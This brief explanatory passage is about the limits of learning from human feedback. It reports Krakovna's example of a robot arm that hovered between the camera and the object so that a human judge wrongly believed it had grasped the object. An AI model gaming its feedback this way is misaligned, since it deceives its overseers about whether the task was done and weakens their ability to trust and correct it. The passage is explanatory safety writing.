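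Asking people for more feedback can correct many mistakes, but their answers depend on what they can see. Krakovna describes a robot arm that was supposed to use human judgments to learn to grasp an object. Instead, it hovered between the camera and the object, and the person judging it thought it had succeeded. A system that treats such approval as evidence will draw the wrong conclusion unless its model of the person accounts for the camera's position.
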